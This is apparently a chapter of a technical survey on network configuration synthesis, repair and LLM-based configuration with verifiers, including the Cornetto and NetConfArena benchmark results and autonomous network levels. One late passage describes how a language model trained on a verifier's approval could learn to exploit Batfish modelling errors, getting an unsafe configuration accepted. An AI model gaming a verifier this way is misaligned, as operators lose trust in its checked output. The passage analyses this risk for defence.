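`PCust` stands for the customer's addresses, and `end(Cust)` requires every path to end at the customer. Propane's *Language Overview* explains that each constraint represents a ranked set of paths, of which every router uses the best one available. For traffic that starts inside the provider's network, the compiler expands the constraint into two regular expressions, where `in` means any of the provider's routers and the star allows any number of them:

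1. in\* · X · Cust
2. in\* · Y · Cust

The rank of a path *p* is the pair

(the smallest *i* for which *p* matches expression *i*, the length of *p*).

The compiler compares the first numbers and uses length only to break ties.

BGP announcements travel in the opposite direction to traffic, so the compiler reverses the expressions and turns each into a finite automaton. It then combines the automata with the topology into a product graph, in which each node pairs a router with the current state of every automaton. An announcement that the customer sends to X can match only the first expression, however far it spreads, and one sent to Y can match only the second. Each router therefore has two nodes, such as Z₁ for announcements that entered at X and Z₂ for those that entered at Y.

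For each router, the compiler must decide which node to prefer. Preferring Z₁ to Z₂ is "regret-free" if, whatever links fail, choosing Z₁ never leads to a worse path than choosing Z₂. Testing every set of failures would take too long, so the compiler follows the edges from both nodes in parallel. For each step from Z₂ to another router, it looks for a matching step from Z₁, or for a node of that router that every announcement must pass through before reaching Z₁. The matching node must have at least as good a rank.

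The check succeeds for all three routers here. In the resulting configuration, X attaches tag 1 to the customer's announcement and Y attaches tag 2, and every router gives tag 1 a preference of 200 and tag 2 a preference of 100. The routers then handle failures without further instructions:

| Links down | Path from Z to the customer |
|---|---|
| none | Z → X → Cust |
| Z–X | Z → Y → X → Cust |
| X–Cust | Z → Y → Cust |
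| X–Cust and Y–Cust | none; Z drops the traffic |

In the second row, Z → Y → Cust would be shorter, but it would use the expensive link while a path through X still exists. The last row complies with the policy because Propane guarantees that traffic takes only permitted paths, not that a path always exists.

BGP can't implement every policy. Suppose router A should use the path A–B–D–E–G, with A–C–D–F–G as the only backup. Router D must choose between E and F, but the right choice depends on whether the A–B link works, which D can't detect. If D chooses E and the A–B link fails, A's traffic takes the forbidden path A–C–D–E–G. Filtering out that path would leave A with no route, even though the backup works. Propane finds no choice for D that is right in both cases, so it rejects the policy before deployment. Its check is conservative, so it may also reject some policies that BGP could implement.

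The guarantee covers any number of failures, with one exception. A router may announce a large block of addresses as long as it can reach part of the block, so after certain failures it attracts traffic it can't deliver. For these blocks, Propane computes only a lower bound on the number of failures needed to cause this problem.

Beckett and colleagues translated the routing policies of a large cloud provider's backbone and data centres. The backbone policy took 43 lines and the data centre policy 31, not counting definitions such as lists of customers. Compilation took less than nine minutes for the largest data centre they tried and less than three for the largest backbone, though both topologies were artificial.

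### NetComplete: filling in a sketch

Propane's compiler decides how to implement the policy. NetComplete leaves more of that decision to the engineer, who writes a configuration sketch with holes for a solver to fill. For router Z, the sketch might be:

```
routes with tag 1: preference ?a
routes with tag 2: preference ?b
```

The solver receives a formula for how the protocols behave, much like Minesweeper's *N*, but with the holes as additional variables. Here the requirement reduces to *a* > *b*. If the engineer has already set *b* to 150, the solver can choose 200 for *a*. If the engineer also insists that no preference exceed 150, there is no solution, and the engineer has to change the sketch or the requirement.

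A synthesiser that finds values allowing one good stable state must also exclude bad ones or assume that they do not occur. In a network like DISAGREE, the same configuration may allow both good and bad stable states.

*NetComplete* (El-Hassany, Tsankov and colleagues, 2018) reports that its tool can configure networks of up to 200 routers within a few minutes. Propane can handle much larger networks, but NetComplete lets the engineer control the structure of the configuration and leave working parts unchanged.

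### Repair

Most operators already have a configuration and would rather correct a few lines than replace it. CPR and AED search for the smallest change that makes the configuration comply with the policy again. One way to express "smallest" is to give a solver hard constraints, which it must satisfy, and soft constraints, which it satisfies as far as possible.

A small OSPF example comes from Yang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Distributed Routing Configurations Using Selective Symbolic Simulation*. Router A can reach D through B, at a cost of 1 + 2, or through C, at a cost of 3 + 4. The operator wants A to use C, while B and C keep their direct links to D. The hard constraints are

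AB + BD > AC + CD,
AB + AC + CD > BD,
AC + AB + BD > CD,

and the soft constraints are that each link keeps its old cost. Raising AB from 1 to 7 satisfies all the hard constraints and breaks only one soft constraint. So does raising BD from 2 to 7. Counting changes therefore doesn't identify a single best repair, and the operator may care which link becomes more expensive for other traffic.

CPR uses a graph similar to ARC's, and it also can't handle BGP preferences. AED replaces values in the existing configuration with variables and solves one formula for the whole network. Yang and colleagues argue that such formulas become too large and may have no solution. For instance, if a single rule sets the preference for two blocks of addresses, one may need a value above 100 and the other a value below 100.

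Their own tool, S²Sim, avoids this by adding narrower rules. They illustrate it with six routers, A to F, that send traffic to an address block at D. Everyone must be able to reach D, A's traffic must pass through C, and F's must avoid B. The configuration has two errors. C withholds its route from B, so A's traffic goes through B and E instead of C. F also prefers any route that includes C. Correcting C alone would satisfy the requirement for A, but F would then switch to F–A–B–C–D and violate its own. S²Sim repairs both errors together:

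1. It simulates the configuration and keeps as many of the acceptable paths as possible. For A, it finds the new path A–B–C–D, which also requires B to send its traffic through C.
2. It converts the desired paths into contracts, which state what each router must accept, prefer and announce. For example, C must announce its route to B, and F must prefer F–E–D.
3. It simulates the original configuration again. Whenever a router would break a contract, S²Sim records the violation, makes the simulated router comply, and continues. This is selective symbolic simulation, and it reveals F's error, which would otherwise appear only after someone had corrected C.
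4. It traces each violation to the responsible lines and inserts a rule above them that matches only the route in question. A solver fills in the values, such as a preference below 80 for F's unwanted route.

To tolerate *k* link failures, S²Sim looks for *k* + 1 paths with no link in common, the condition that ARC checks.

When Yang and colleagues gave CPR the same network, it added an ACL that blocked all traffic from A to D. They also injected ten types of error found in real networks into the six-router example, one at a time. S²Sim handled all ten and CPR handled five. CEL, which locates errors but does not repair them, handled six. These results come from S²Sim's own designers and cover only a tiny network.

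S²Sim took up to 20 seconds on real configurations from a cloud provider's 88-router backbone and four networks of 36 to 106 routers that connect radio base stations. It took up to 15 minutes on artificial networks with thousands of routers, but these tests had at most about ten requirements, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of requirements. A specification mined by Config2Spec can contain thousands of policies, so a repair that has to satisfy all of them could take far longer.

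S²Sim minimises changes to the paths, but a small change in paths may still require many edits, so its repair may not be the smallest. It also can't guarantee that a repaired network with several stable states will settle in the intended one.

### Changing a live network

A network can be unsafe during a change even if the final configuration is correct. Suppose the three-site company wants to replace the ACL on R2 with one on R3's port to the door controllers, to protect them whichever path the traffic takes. If an engineer deletes the old ACL first, anyone can reach the controllers until the new one is in place. Adding the new ACL first keeps them protected during the change.

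Alibaba's Jinjing handles the first part of this task, working out the new ACLs. The operator describes the intended change in a small language. For example, the operator might specify that the same traffic should get through after the ACL moves, except for traffic to the door controllers over the direct line. Jinjing can check a planned update, correct it or generate the new rules.

Snowcap searches for an order of the steps in a configuration change such that every intermediate configuration meets the specification. Ten steps have 3,628,800 possible orders, and some may pass through a configuration that violates the specification even though the first and last configurations are both correct. NetPlumber's designers had encountered this ordering problem on Google's network. Some changes have no safe order, so the operator must add an intermediate step or accept a temporary violation.

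### Objections from operators

An incomplete specification is more dangerous in synthesis than in verification, because a synthesiser may generate a new configuration that violates the missing policy, whereas a verifier only fails to check it. The cloud provider that supplied Propane's test policies had documented them in English, yet the backbone's operator noticed that one was missing.

Sketches and repair reduce this risk by keeping most of the existing configuration, but they don't remove it. A repair can satisfy an incomplete specification and still change traffic that the operator meant to leave alone. The method in *Towards Practical Network Verification and Repair in Real-World Networks* (Shiiba, 2026) identifies these side effects, adds conditions to the specification to prevent them, and repeats the repair.

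Engineers may also find generated configurations unfamiliar, and they have to understand them quickly during an outage. Beckett and colleagues found that Propane's configurations were about as long as the BGP parts of the backbone's own, but used different mechanisms. For example, the operators had organised their tags into groups, which were easier to maintain than Propane's flat list.

The objection about change is more serious. Two major cloud providers told the designers of Propane that operators of large networks were reluctant to use synthesis because adding one router meant running the compiler again, which might produce a completely different set of configurations. *Network Configuration Synthesis with Abstract Topologies* (Beckett, Mahajan and colleagues, 2017) introduces Propane/AT, which works with roles instead of individual devices. For example, an operator might specify that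 every switch at the top of a server rack connects to at least two switches in the layer above. Propane/AT then generates one template for each role and proves the templates correct for every network that fits the description.

Engineers can read a handful of templates instead of hundreds of configurations. When the network grows in a way the description already covers, only devices that gain or lose a neighbour need new configurations. Large networks took less than ten seconds to compile, up to 100 times faster than with Propane.

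This handles changes in topology but not in policy. In a 2019 reflection, also titled *Don’t Mind the Gap*, Beckett, Mahajan and colleagues suggest using repair to adapt existing configurations to a new policy. They also acknowledge that Propane was designed for new networks. An operator introducing it into an existing network would first need a specification of what that network does, so the difficulties of mining one with Config2Spec or Anime apply here too.

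Mahajan, one of Propane's designers, later raised broader doubts about synthesis in the slides for *The bane of network operations*. He asks what happens when a new type of device arrives or engineers have to work around a bug. He conjectures that tools that don't plan for such changes can make a network harder to manage in the long run, and that this is why engineers prefer tools that let them specify each step over tools that let them specify only the result. He offers no measurements, but his conjecture is consistent with Shiiba's observation that operators have not widely adopted automatic repair.

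## Language models that write configurations for a verifier to check

A synthesiser such as Propane is trustworthy because of how its algorithm works, but it handles only the features that its designers built in. A large language model can write commands for almost any feature and vendor, with no guarantee that they are right. Researchers therefore combine the model with a checker in a propose-and-check loop:

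1. An operator makes a request, usually in plain English.
2. The model writes a candidate configuration.
3. The checker accepts the candidate, or rejects it with evidence such as a faulty line or a counterexample.
4. After a rejection, the model revises the candidate and submits it again.

The loop ends when the checker accepts a candidate or the attempts run out. If the attempts run out, a person usually takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues' gatekeeper has the same structure, so these experiments are the closest networking has come to a trial of guaranteed-safe AI.

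### What acceptance proves

Systems that use this loop differ greatly in what they check. The operator of the three-site network might ask a model to block all traffic to the door controllers (10.3.9.0/24) and leave everything else at the branch reachable.

| Check | What acceptance proves | A fault it would still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | the router can parse the commands | /16 in place of /24 |
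| A necessary condition, such as "every address in the ACL appears in the request" | the candidate does not have this one kind of error | "permit" and "deny" the wrong way round |
| One simulated data plane | the specification holds for every header while all links are up | no filter on the direct line from R1 to R3 |
| All environments | the specification holds whichever links fail and whatever outsiders announce | anything the specification leaves out |

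The last two results also depend on an accurate model of the routers.

A check is sound if every candidate that passes it satisfies the specification. A check is a necessary condition if every correct candidate passes it. A candidate that fails a necessary condition is therefore wrong, but one that passes may still violate the specification.

### The first experiments

Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried the loop with GPT-4 in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* They had no API access to GPT-4, so they pasted each automatically generated prompt into ChatGPT by hand.

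The first task was to translate a router's configuration from Cisco's format to Juniper's. Batfish checked the syntax, Campion compared the translation with the original, and a script turned their reports into English prompts for the language model. One prompt described a link whose OSPF cost was 1 in the original and 0 in the translation. This task needs no separate specification, because the original configuration serves as one.

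GPT-4 corrected many errors when told about them, but it sometimes introduced new ones or brought back old ones. One persistent error was in translating a list that matched 1.2.3.0/24 and every smaller block inside it. GPT-4 often left out the smaller blocks, and when told so, it sometimes invented a notation that Juniper routers don't accept. In another persistent error, the Juniper version passed on some routes that the original did not. GPT-4 usually changed nothing after the automatic prompt, and fixed the error only when a person told it which condition to add. The translation passed both checks after about 20 automatic prompts and two human ones.

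The second task was to configure seven routers so that no internet provider could reach another through the network. Mondal and colleagues first gave GPT-4 this policy for the whole network. When they responded to its mistakes with a counterexample packet, like those Minesweeper produces, GPT-4 kept switching between wrong strategies. It did better when they divided the policy into rules for each router, as Lightyear does, and reported which rule a router had broken.

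Even then, GPT-4 made one mistake that the automatic feedback could not correct. The central router had to tag each provider's routes and use the tags to block those routes from being sent to any other provider. GPT-4 put all the tags as conditions in one rule, which blocks a route only if it has every tag. Each route had only one tag, so the filter blocked none. Batfish returned a route that the filter should have blocked, but GPT-4 did not correct the filter until a person told it to write a separate rule for each tag. This task took 12 automatic prompts and two human ones.

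The researchers call the ratio of automatic to human prompts "leverage". It was 10 for the translation and 6 for the seven routers. They acknowledge that leverage would fall if a better model made fewer mistakes, so a high value is partly a result of poor first drafts. The ratio also leaves out the time people spend on prompts. The more useful results are that both loops ended with configurations that passed the checks, and that feedback about one router helped where feedback about the whole network didn't.

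Few of the systems that followed had a verifier. *Making Network Configuration Human Friendly* (2023) described a design with one, but the researchers checked the prototype's output by hand. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) compared nine earlier systems and credited only the 2023 work by Mondal and colleagues with verification.

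### Feedback needs facts about the network

A checker can't supply information that the model lacks. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025) gave GPT-4o 13 requests for a network of four switches and ran each three times. Their system could retrieve facts about the network's current state, such as interface names and existing addresses, and it checked the syntax of each result. People with networking expertise then judged whether the final configurations were correct:

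| Set-up | Correct |
|---|---|
| syntax verifier only | 0% |
| state in plain language, no verifier | 33.33% |
| state as raw configuration files, with verifier | 46.15% |
| state in plain language, with verifier | 76.92% |

Without the retrieved state, GPT-4o invented details of the network for every request, and a syntax check can't detect an invented address in the right format. Describing the state in English helped much more than quoting the files, though the sample is small. The remaining errors included inconsistent addresses, switches with missing configurations, and ACLs without the necessary "deny" rules. An ACL without those rules is syntactically valid but could let anyone access the door controllers.

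Qi, Yu and Huang (2025) used a stronger check in *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis*. Their system retrieves a known working configuration for a similar network and gives it to the model as an example. A verifier then builds the requested network in software containers, runs the candidate configuration, and tests whether routers connect to their neighbours and selected endpoints can reach each other. Of 628 cases, 54.0% passed within five attempts and 88.2% within 20. Without the retrieved example, 71.8% passed within 20. However, passing means only that a configuration satisfied the system's own verifier. Lin and colleagues' lower figure is in one way better evidence, because people judged the configurations after the automatic check.

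In some systems the "verifier" is another language model. Sarıdaş, Salan and colleagues (2026) describe one for 5G base stations in *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration*. One set of agents writes the configuration in parts, and another looks for missing parameters and invalid values and sends faulty parts back. The checking helped, and 94.4% of the configurations then started a base station in a simulator without errors and matched the request. But a language model's acceptance doesn't prove any of the properties in the table of checks above, not even that the syntax is valid.

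### Cornetto: repairing large networks

All these tests used small networks or simple tasks. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues built a benchmark called Cornetto, described in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026), with 231 faulty networks of 20 to 754 nodes each. Real configurations are confidential, so they generated artificial ones on real network layouts, using a method adapted from Metha. They introduced 27 types of error, such as swapping a neighbour's incoming and outgoing filters or putting a rule that denies everything at the top of an ACL. They used each type alone and also made 50 combinations of two to eight faults, then applied these 77 sets to a small, a medium and a large network to produce the 231 cases.

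On average, a network has 16,100 lines of configuration. The faults change 0.44% of the lines but violate 6.8% of the policies, and almost half in the worst case. A model receives the layout, the faulty configurations and a list of violated policies. It has to identify the faulty routers, explain the faults and propose edits in one answer. It gets a second try only if the program can't interpret the answer.

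Batfish simulates the repaired network and compares it with policies that Config2Spec's method has mined from the original, fault-free one. If *F* is the number of violations that the model repairs, *U* the number that remain and *N* the number of new ones, the two main scores are

fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *N*),

regression rate = *N* / (*F* + *U* + *N*).

Suppose a fault violates 100 policies, and a model's edits restore 80 of them but break 20 others. The fix score is 80/120, or 67%, and the regression rate is 20/120, or 17%. A case counts as fully repaired only if no violations remain, old or new.

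| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.5% | 4.9% | about 3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 2.0% | about 1% |

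(For the last two models, the paper prints 0.03 and 0.01 in the final column. These must be proportions, since a single case is already 0.4% of the total.)

The best model fully repaired 59 of the 231 networks, so a gatekeeper that required a perfect result would have rejected about three-quarters of its proposals. A model with a high fix score can still be unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro restored slightly more than Claude 4.5 Opus on average, but it caused four times as many regressions and fully repaired fewer networks.

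Models did worse on larger networks, and when there were several faults they often found only some of them. Giving them only the files that contained faults usually made the results worse. The correct files probably help because some errors can be seen only by comparing files. For example, if a router's file has the wrong network number for its neighbour, the right number is in the neighbour's file. Some models also identified a fault correctly but failed to repair it.

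Cornetto checks only one environment, with no link failures beyond those that the faults themselves cause, so a model could restore traffic over a path that has lost its backup and still get a full score. Protogeros and colleagues argue that testing more environments would be premature because models already struggle with one. The mined policies can also be too strict, because they rest on the assumption that everything the original network did was intended. A repair that sends traffic over a different but acceptable path may count as a regression.

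The models tested in Cornetto date from late 2025 and answered once, without feedback from a verifier. Newer models, or models that can revise their answers using a verifier's feedback, might score higher than 25.5%.

### Agents with access to a verifier

Cornetto's four designers also tested a loop on its networks in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let models work as agents, with up to 30 steps in which to open configuration files, edit a working copy and, in some runs, call Cornetto's verifier. These are the results for two of the four models, with GPT-5 mini's single-answer result from the original benchmark for comparison:

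| Model and set-up | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, single answer | 33.9% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent without verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with verifier and all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent without verifier | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent with verifier | 20.0% | 2.9% |
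| Qwen3.5-9B, agent with verifier and all files supplied at the start | 14.8% | 8.3% |

Working in steps without a verifier accounted for most of the reduction in GPT-5 mini's regressions. Adding the verifier reduced them further but also lowered the fix score. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the model more cautious. Another possible reason is that each call to the verifier used one of the 30 steps. When the model had all the files from the start and didn't need to use steps to open them, its fix score rose to 49.1%. Qwen, a much smaller model, did better when it opened only the files it selected.

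Before submitting, the agents could see the verifier's breakdown of repaired, remaining and new violations, which the researchers also used for grading. Some regressions still remained because the verifier couldn't block submissions. If an agent used up its steps, the system submitted whatever it had. Discarding any edit that caused a new violation would have reduced accepted regressions to zero by Cornetto's measure.

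*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps its tests hidden from the agent. The agent types commands into emulated routers that run vendors' software. It can read and change configurations, run diagnostic commands, wait for routing to settle and submit the result. In one task, the agent has to steer traffic for particular addresses by making some routes look longer. It must choose the right router, interface and direction for the adjustment, and a mistake in any of these sends traffic the wrong way.

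The benchmark has 96 task templates, which produce 480 tasks with different addresses and settings so that a memorised answer won't work. Across 3,840 runs, agents with the strongest models solved many tasks, but their reliability varied with the setting. Weaker models often failed because they departed from values given in the task, planned badly, or stopped after an unexpected response from a router, rather than because they didn't know the commands. A verifier would catch the effects of such failures, but it couldn't make the agent carry on. The hidden checks are tests, so a configuration with a full score may still fail in cases they don't try.

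### Touchstone: checks that catch only some errors

A full verifier is not always available, and operators may not want to send confidential configurations to an outside company's model. Masood and Nofal's *Can You Check That?* (2026) addresses both problems with Touchstone, a system that runs seven small language models on the operator's own machines. Touchstone combines the models' answers by a weighted vote and tests the result with a check that takes little computation. If confidence in the result is too low, it sends the task to GPT-5.5.

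Let *P(x, y)* mean that *y* is a correct answer to request *x*, and let *s* be any facts about the network that the check uses. The check *Q* is a necessary condition:

*P(x, y)* ⇒ *Q(x, y, s)*.

Three of Touchstone's tasks come from NetConfEval, a 2024 benchmark. They are translating English requirements into a formal specification, deciding whether the requirements contradict each other, and writing a program that computes routes. According to *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo was almost perfect at simple translations in NetConfEval but did worse on complex ones. Touchstone's other tasks include turning lines from system logs into general templates.

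| Task | What the check requires | False accepts | Sent to GPT-5.5 | Touchstone's accuracy | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict detection | the answer is "conflict" if the request both allows and forbids the same traffic | 0% | 16% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Intent translation | every place and address is in the request, and the number of rules roughly matches | 5.6% | 17% | 93.8% | 99.2% |
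| Log parsing, three datasets | the template can reproduce the original line | 14.4–30.0% | 7–42% | 87.7–99.7% | 91.7–99.7% |

A false accept is a wrong answer that the check accepted. The log check is weak because a template that is too general can still reproduce the line. For example, a template with only a wildcard would fit every line in the log.

The zero for conflict detection is less impressive given that Touchstone still got seven of the 500 cases wrong, while GPT-5.5 got all of them right on its own. The errors therefore probably occurred when the check found no contradiction and Touchstone relied on the small models' vote. The check can prove that a contradiction exists, but it cannot rule one out, because it may have misread a sentence.

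The checks seem to account for most of Touchstone's success. On intent translation, it raised accuracy from 74.0% for the best small model to 93.8%. On a multiple-choice test of telecommunications knowledge, which has no such check, it gained only 0.2 percentage points. But a strong check isn't enough if the models can't produce a good candidate. Touchstone checks routing programs by running them on test cases. The small models together solved two of the eight routing tasks, and Touchstone sent the other six to GPT-5.5.

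The false-accept rate depends on the models as well as the check. Let *r* be the share of candidates that are correct, and *f* the share of incorrect candidates that pass. Since every correct candidate passes, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is

(1 − *r*)*f* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct configuration and 10% of incorrect ones. If 90% of the configurations a model writes are correct, 1.1% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only 10% are correct, 47% of the accepted ones are wrong. An operator who replaces the model therefore has to measure again what share of accepted configurations are wrong, even if the verifier stays the same.

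Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong configuration will pass the verifier. If a model never finds the right answer and each wrong candidate has an independent 5% chance of passing, a loop of up to 20 attempts will accept a wrong answer 64% of the time.

### Does a sound check make the proposer's reliability irrelevant?

If the check is sound, *f* is zero, so the formula above is also zero for any *r* greater than zero. An accepted configuration satisfies the specification in the verifier's model, whether a careful engineer or a very unreliable language model wrote it. This is the central claim of guaranteed-safe AI, and it is correct within the limits of the specification and the model.

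Even with a verifier, an unreliable model may not be good enough. The verifier can reject bad configurations but can't produce good ones, and the model tends to repeat its mistakes when it tries again. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, 46% of the cases were still unsolved after five attempts and 11.8% after 20. If every case had been equally hard and every attempt independent, only 0.46⁴, or 4.5%, would have been unsolved after 20. Rejecting a configuration is safe when the existing network works, but Cornetto's networks are already broken, and rejecting every repair leaves them broken.

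The proposer's reliability also matters for everything the specification omits. If the three-site company's specification only protects the door controllers, a good engineer would still keep the staff machines reachable without being told. A language model in a loop receives repeated counterexamples, each showing a packet that reaches the controllers. It can always remove a counterexample by blocking more traffic, which may also cut off the staff machines.

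A language model trained to satisfy a verifier can learn to exploit errors in how the verifier models routers. In Metha's example, a leftover command to announce a large block of addresses once made Batfish wrongly treat the critical machines, zone 51, as isolated. An engineer would rarely write that command by accident, but a language model trained to satisfy that version of Batfish might have learned to add it instead of the missing ACL. Batfish would have accepted the configuration, and the real router would have let the traffic through.

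Training a model on a verifier's feedback is a realistic prospect. Liu and colleagues propose using successful runs as training examples, and Asadli and colleagues report growing interest in training agents by rewarding individual steps. If the reward is a verifier's approval, training also reinforces configurations that the verifier wrongly approves. The ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' bound would then have to hold for the configurations that the trained model chooses, and an error rate measured on engineers' configurations could be far too low. One defence is to keep the final check separate from the one that gives feedback, as NetConfArena does with its hidden tests. An operator could also run each accepted configuration in an emulator that the model could not access during training, though one run covers only one environment. These experiments measured ordinary mistakes, so they provide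 little evidence about a model that is trying to get a harmful configuration accepted.

Verification provides the least assurance when the same model writes both the configuration and the specification, as GPT-4 does in Clarify, a prototype by Mondal and colleagues for adding rules. Suppose a model misreads 5% of requests. If its two readings were independent, both would be wrong for only 0.25% of requests, and the two misreadings would usually differ. If it makes the same mistake both times, the verifier will approve a wrong configuration for 5% of requests, even if its check is sound.

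Touchstone's intent translation task gives a rough idea of how often a model might write a wrong specification, because its output is a specification. About one in 18 of the translations that Touchstone's check accepted was wrong, and GPT-5.5 by itself got about one in 125 wrong. Lin and colleagues note that NetConfEval's requests come from templates and lack the variety of real ones, so operators' own requests would probably produce more errors. A verifier would then enforce each wrong specification exactly. An independent source for the specification, such as the original configuration in the Cisco translation task, avoids this problem. Otherwise, somebody who knows what the network is for has to read the specification before the loop starts.

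## Automated networks that check each change

The experiments with language models stopped once a checker had accepted a configuration. Many operators want software to also apply changes to the live network and reverse them if they turn out badly, involving engineers only in unusual cases.

### Intent-based, closed-loop and self-driving networks

Operators of an intent-based network specify outcomes, and software works out how to achieve them. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes, without instructions for reaching them. The document expresses the consensus of an internet research group but is not a standard. One of its examples of intent is keeping a customer's traffic off a particular vendor's equipment, even if the service gets worse. A rule that denies traffic to one block of addresses unless it comes from another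 does not count as intent. By this definition, the ACL that protects the door controllers is not intent, although the company's reason for writing it could be.

Some of their examples would be hard to give to a verifier. In one, the network must collect extra measurements whenever delays fluctuate significantly, with "significantly" deliberately left undefined. No program can check this until a person or the system chooses a threshold. Clemm and colleagues expect the system to settle such details by asking the operator questions. They also expect it to keep checking that the network meets the intent, because the network may gradually stop doing so, which they call intent drift.

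Closed-loop automation uses feedback. A script that lowers a link's routing metric every evening regardless of the result is open-loop, but it becomes closed-loop if it measures the traffic afterwards and corrects the metric. In a more ambitious version, called a self-driving or autonomous network, software interprets the network's state, takes objectives and limits into account, and recommends or makes changes within authorised bounds.

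In their survey of network automation, Zhang and colleagues rate a system's authority separately from its intelligence. For example, Google's B4 controller, which steers traffic between data centres, can act on its own within fixed limits. A language model that drafts changes may draw on much broader knowledge, but it is usually not allowed to apply those changes.

### What operators mean by Level 4

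TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies, grades autonomy from 0 to 5 according to who performs five tasks: noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* gives a similar division of tasks for the lowest levels, and Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes the highest:

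| Level | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Execution | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1 | shared | people | people | shared | people |
| 4 | software | software | software | software | shared |
| 5 | software | software | software | software | software |

Operators seldom reach Level 4 for a whole network. A validation covers one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management for radio masts. NBN Co in Australia earned its validation in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless connections. An AI agent predicts the problem, finds its cause and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback. No person intervenes "in the standard operational flow", but that wording does not indicate how often unusual cases occur.

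According to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026), TM Forum's count of Level 4 certifications rose within a year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20, and 87% of them were in Asia. Levels are much lower in surveys that rate whole companies. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) reports that 21% of respondents to a TM Forum survey put their company at Level 3 or above overall. The consultancy Accenture found that 79% of operators were still at Level 0 or 1.

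Much of this evidence begins with operators assessing themselves. TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* describes a questionnaire with weighted scores, and quotes a China Telecom director, Qian Bing, who expected every operator to reach Level 4 by 2025 if nobody outside reviewed the results. TM Forum itself later found the questionnaire too subjective, as Fierce Network reports. In June 2025, it introduced a service that audits the answers, described in TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025). The measurements behind recent claims therefore differ:

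- Telefónica counted 12 Level 4 uses at the end of 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Telefónica advances autonomous network plan, activates edge sites* (2026). They include two tools for software changes and configuration in its Spanish network. The count is Telefónica's own.
- Digital Nasional Berhad, which runs a 5G network in Malaysia, has TM Forum's validation for three of five categories of radio fault. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) gives the company's estimate that these make up 98% of incidents, and notes that people still supervise the system.
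- China Unicom scored 3.8 for fault management in the core of its mobile network. A Chinese government think-tank, CAICT, tested the live network and TM Forum validated the result. According to PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026), a press release, 98.3% of the system's diagnoses succeeded.

The China Unicom result has the strongest evidence, but it concerns how well the system diagnoses faults. The levels measure how much of the work software does, so a high score does not show that the software's changes were proved safe.

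### One change through a guarded loop

A guarded loop puts a verifier between the software's decision and the routers. Suppose the three-site company has the corrected ACL on R2. The link from R1 to R2 can carry 10 Gb/s, and a controller tries to keep the load below 8 Gb/s.

1. **Measure.** The controller finds 9 Gb/s on the link, including 2 Gb/s for the branch. The direct line from R1 to R3 is idle and can carry 3 Gb/s.
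2. **Propose.** It proposes lowering R1's OSPF cost for the direct line from 50 to 15. The path through R2 costs 20, so the branch traffic would move and the load would fall to 7 Gb/s.
3. **Verify.** A separate program copies the current configurations and forwarding tables, labels the snapshot version 41, and computes what the change would do. It rejects the change, because the direct line has no filter and packets from the head office would reach the door controllers. The controller then adds an earlier step, an ACL on R3's port to the door controllers. The verifier accepts the new plan, including the state between the two steps.
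4. **Deploy in stages.** The controller installs the ACL, confirms that R3 has applied it, and only then changes the cost. In a larger network, it would try the change on a few routers first.
5. **Monitor.** It watches the load on both links and sends test packets to the branch.
6. **Roll back.** If the direct line drops traffic, the controller restores the old cost and leaves the new ACL in place.

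Without the third step, the door controllers would have been exposed and nothing would have triggered a rollback. Monitoring would have reported a success because the load would have fallen and every user's connection would have worked.

A rollback also needs checking. The old configuration was safe in version 41, but the network may have changed since then. If another program has moved 2 Gb/s of other traffic onto the link from R1 to R2, restoring the old cost would put 11 Gb/s on a 10 Gb/s link.

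The loop also has to be fast enough. At major events, Viettel's system can adjust mobile coverage in Vietnam in about two minutes, according to VietnamPlus' *Viettel ranks among world leaders in network operations automation capabilities* (2026). The cloud provider that supplied Rela's test cases needed about 140 minutes of simulation before its checks could start. An operator can avoid some of this delay by verifying a range of actions in advance. For example, if the verifier proves that the specification holds for every cost from 15 to 60 on the direct line, the controller can choose any cost in that range without a new proof, as long as the rest of the network still meets the proof's conditions.

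### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

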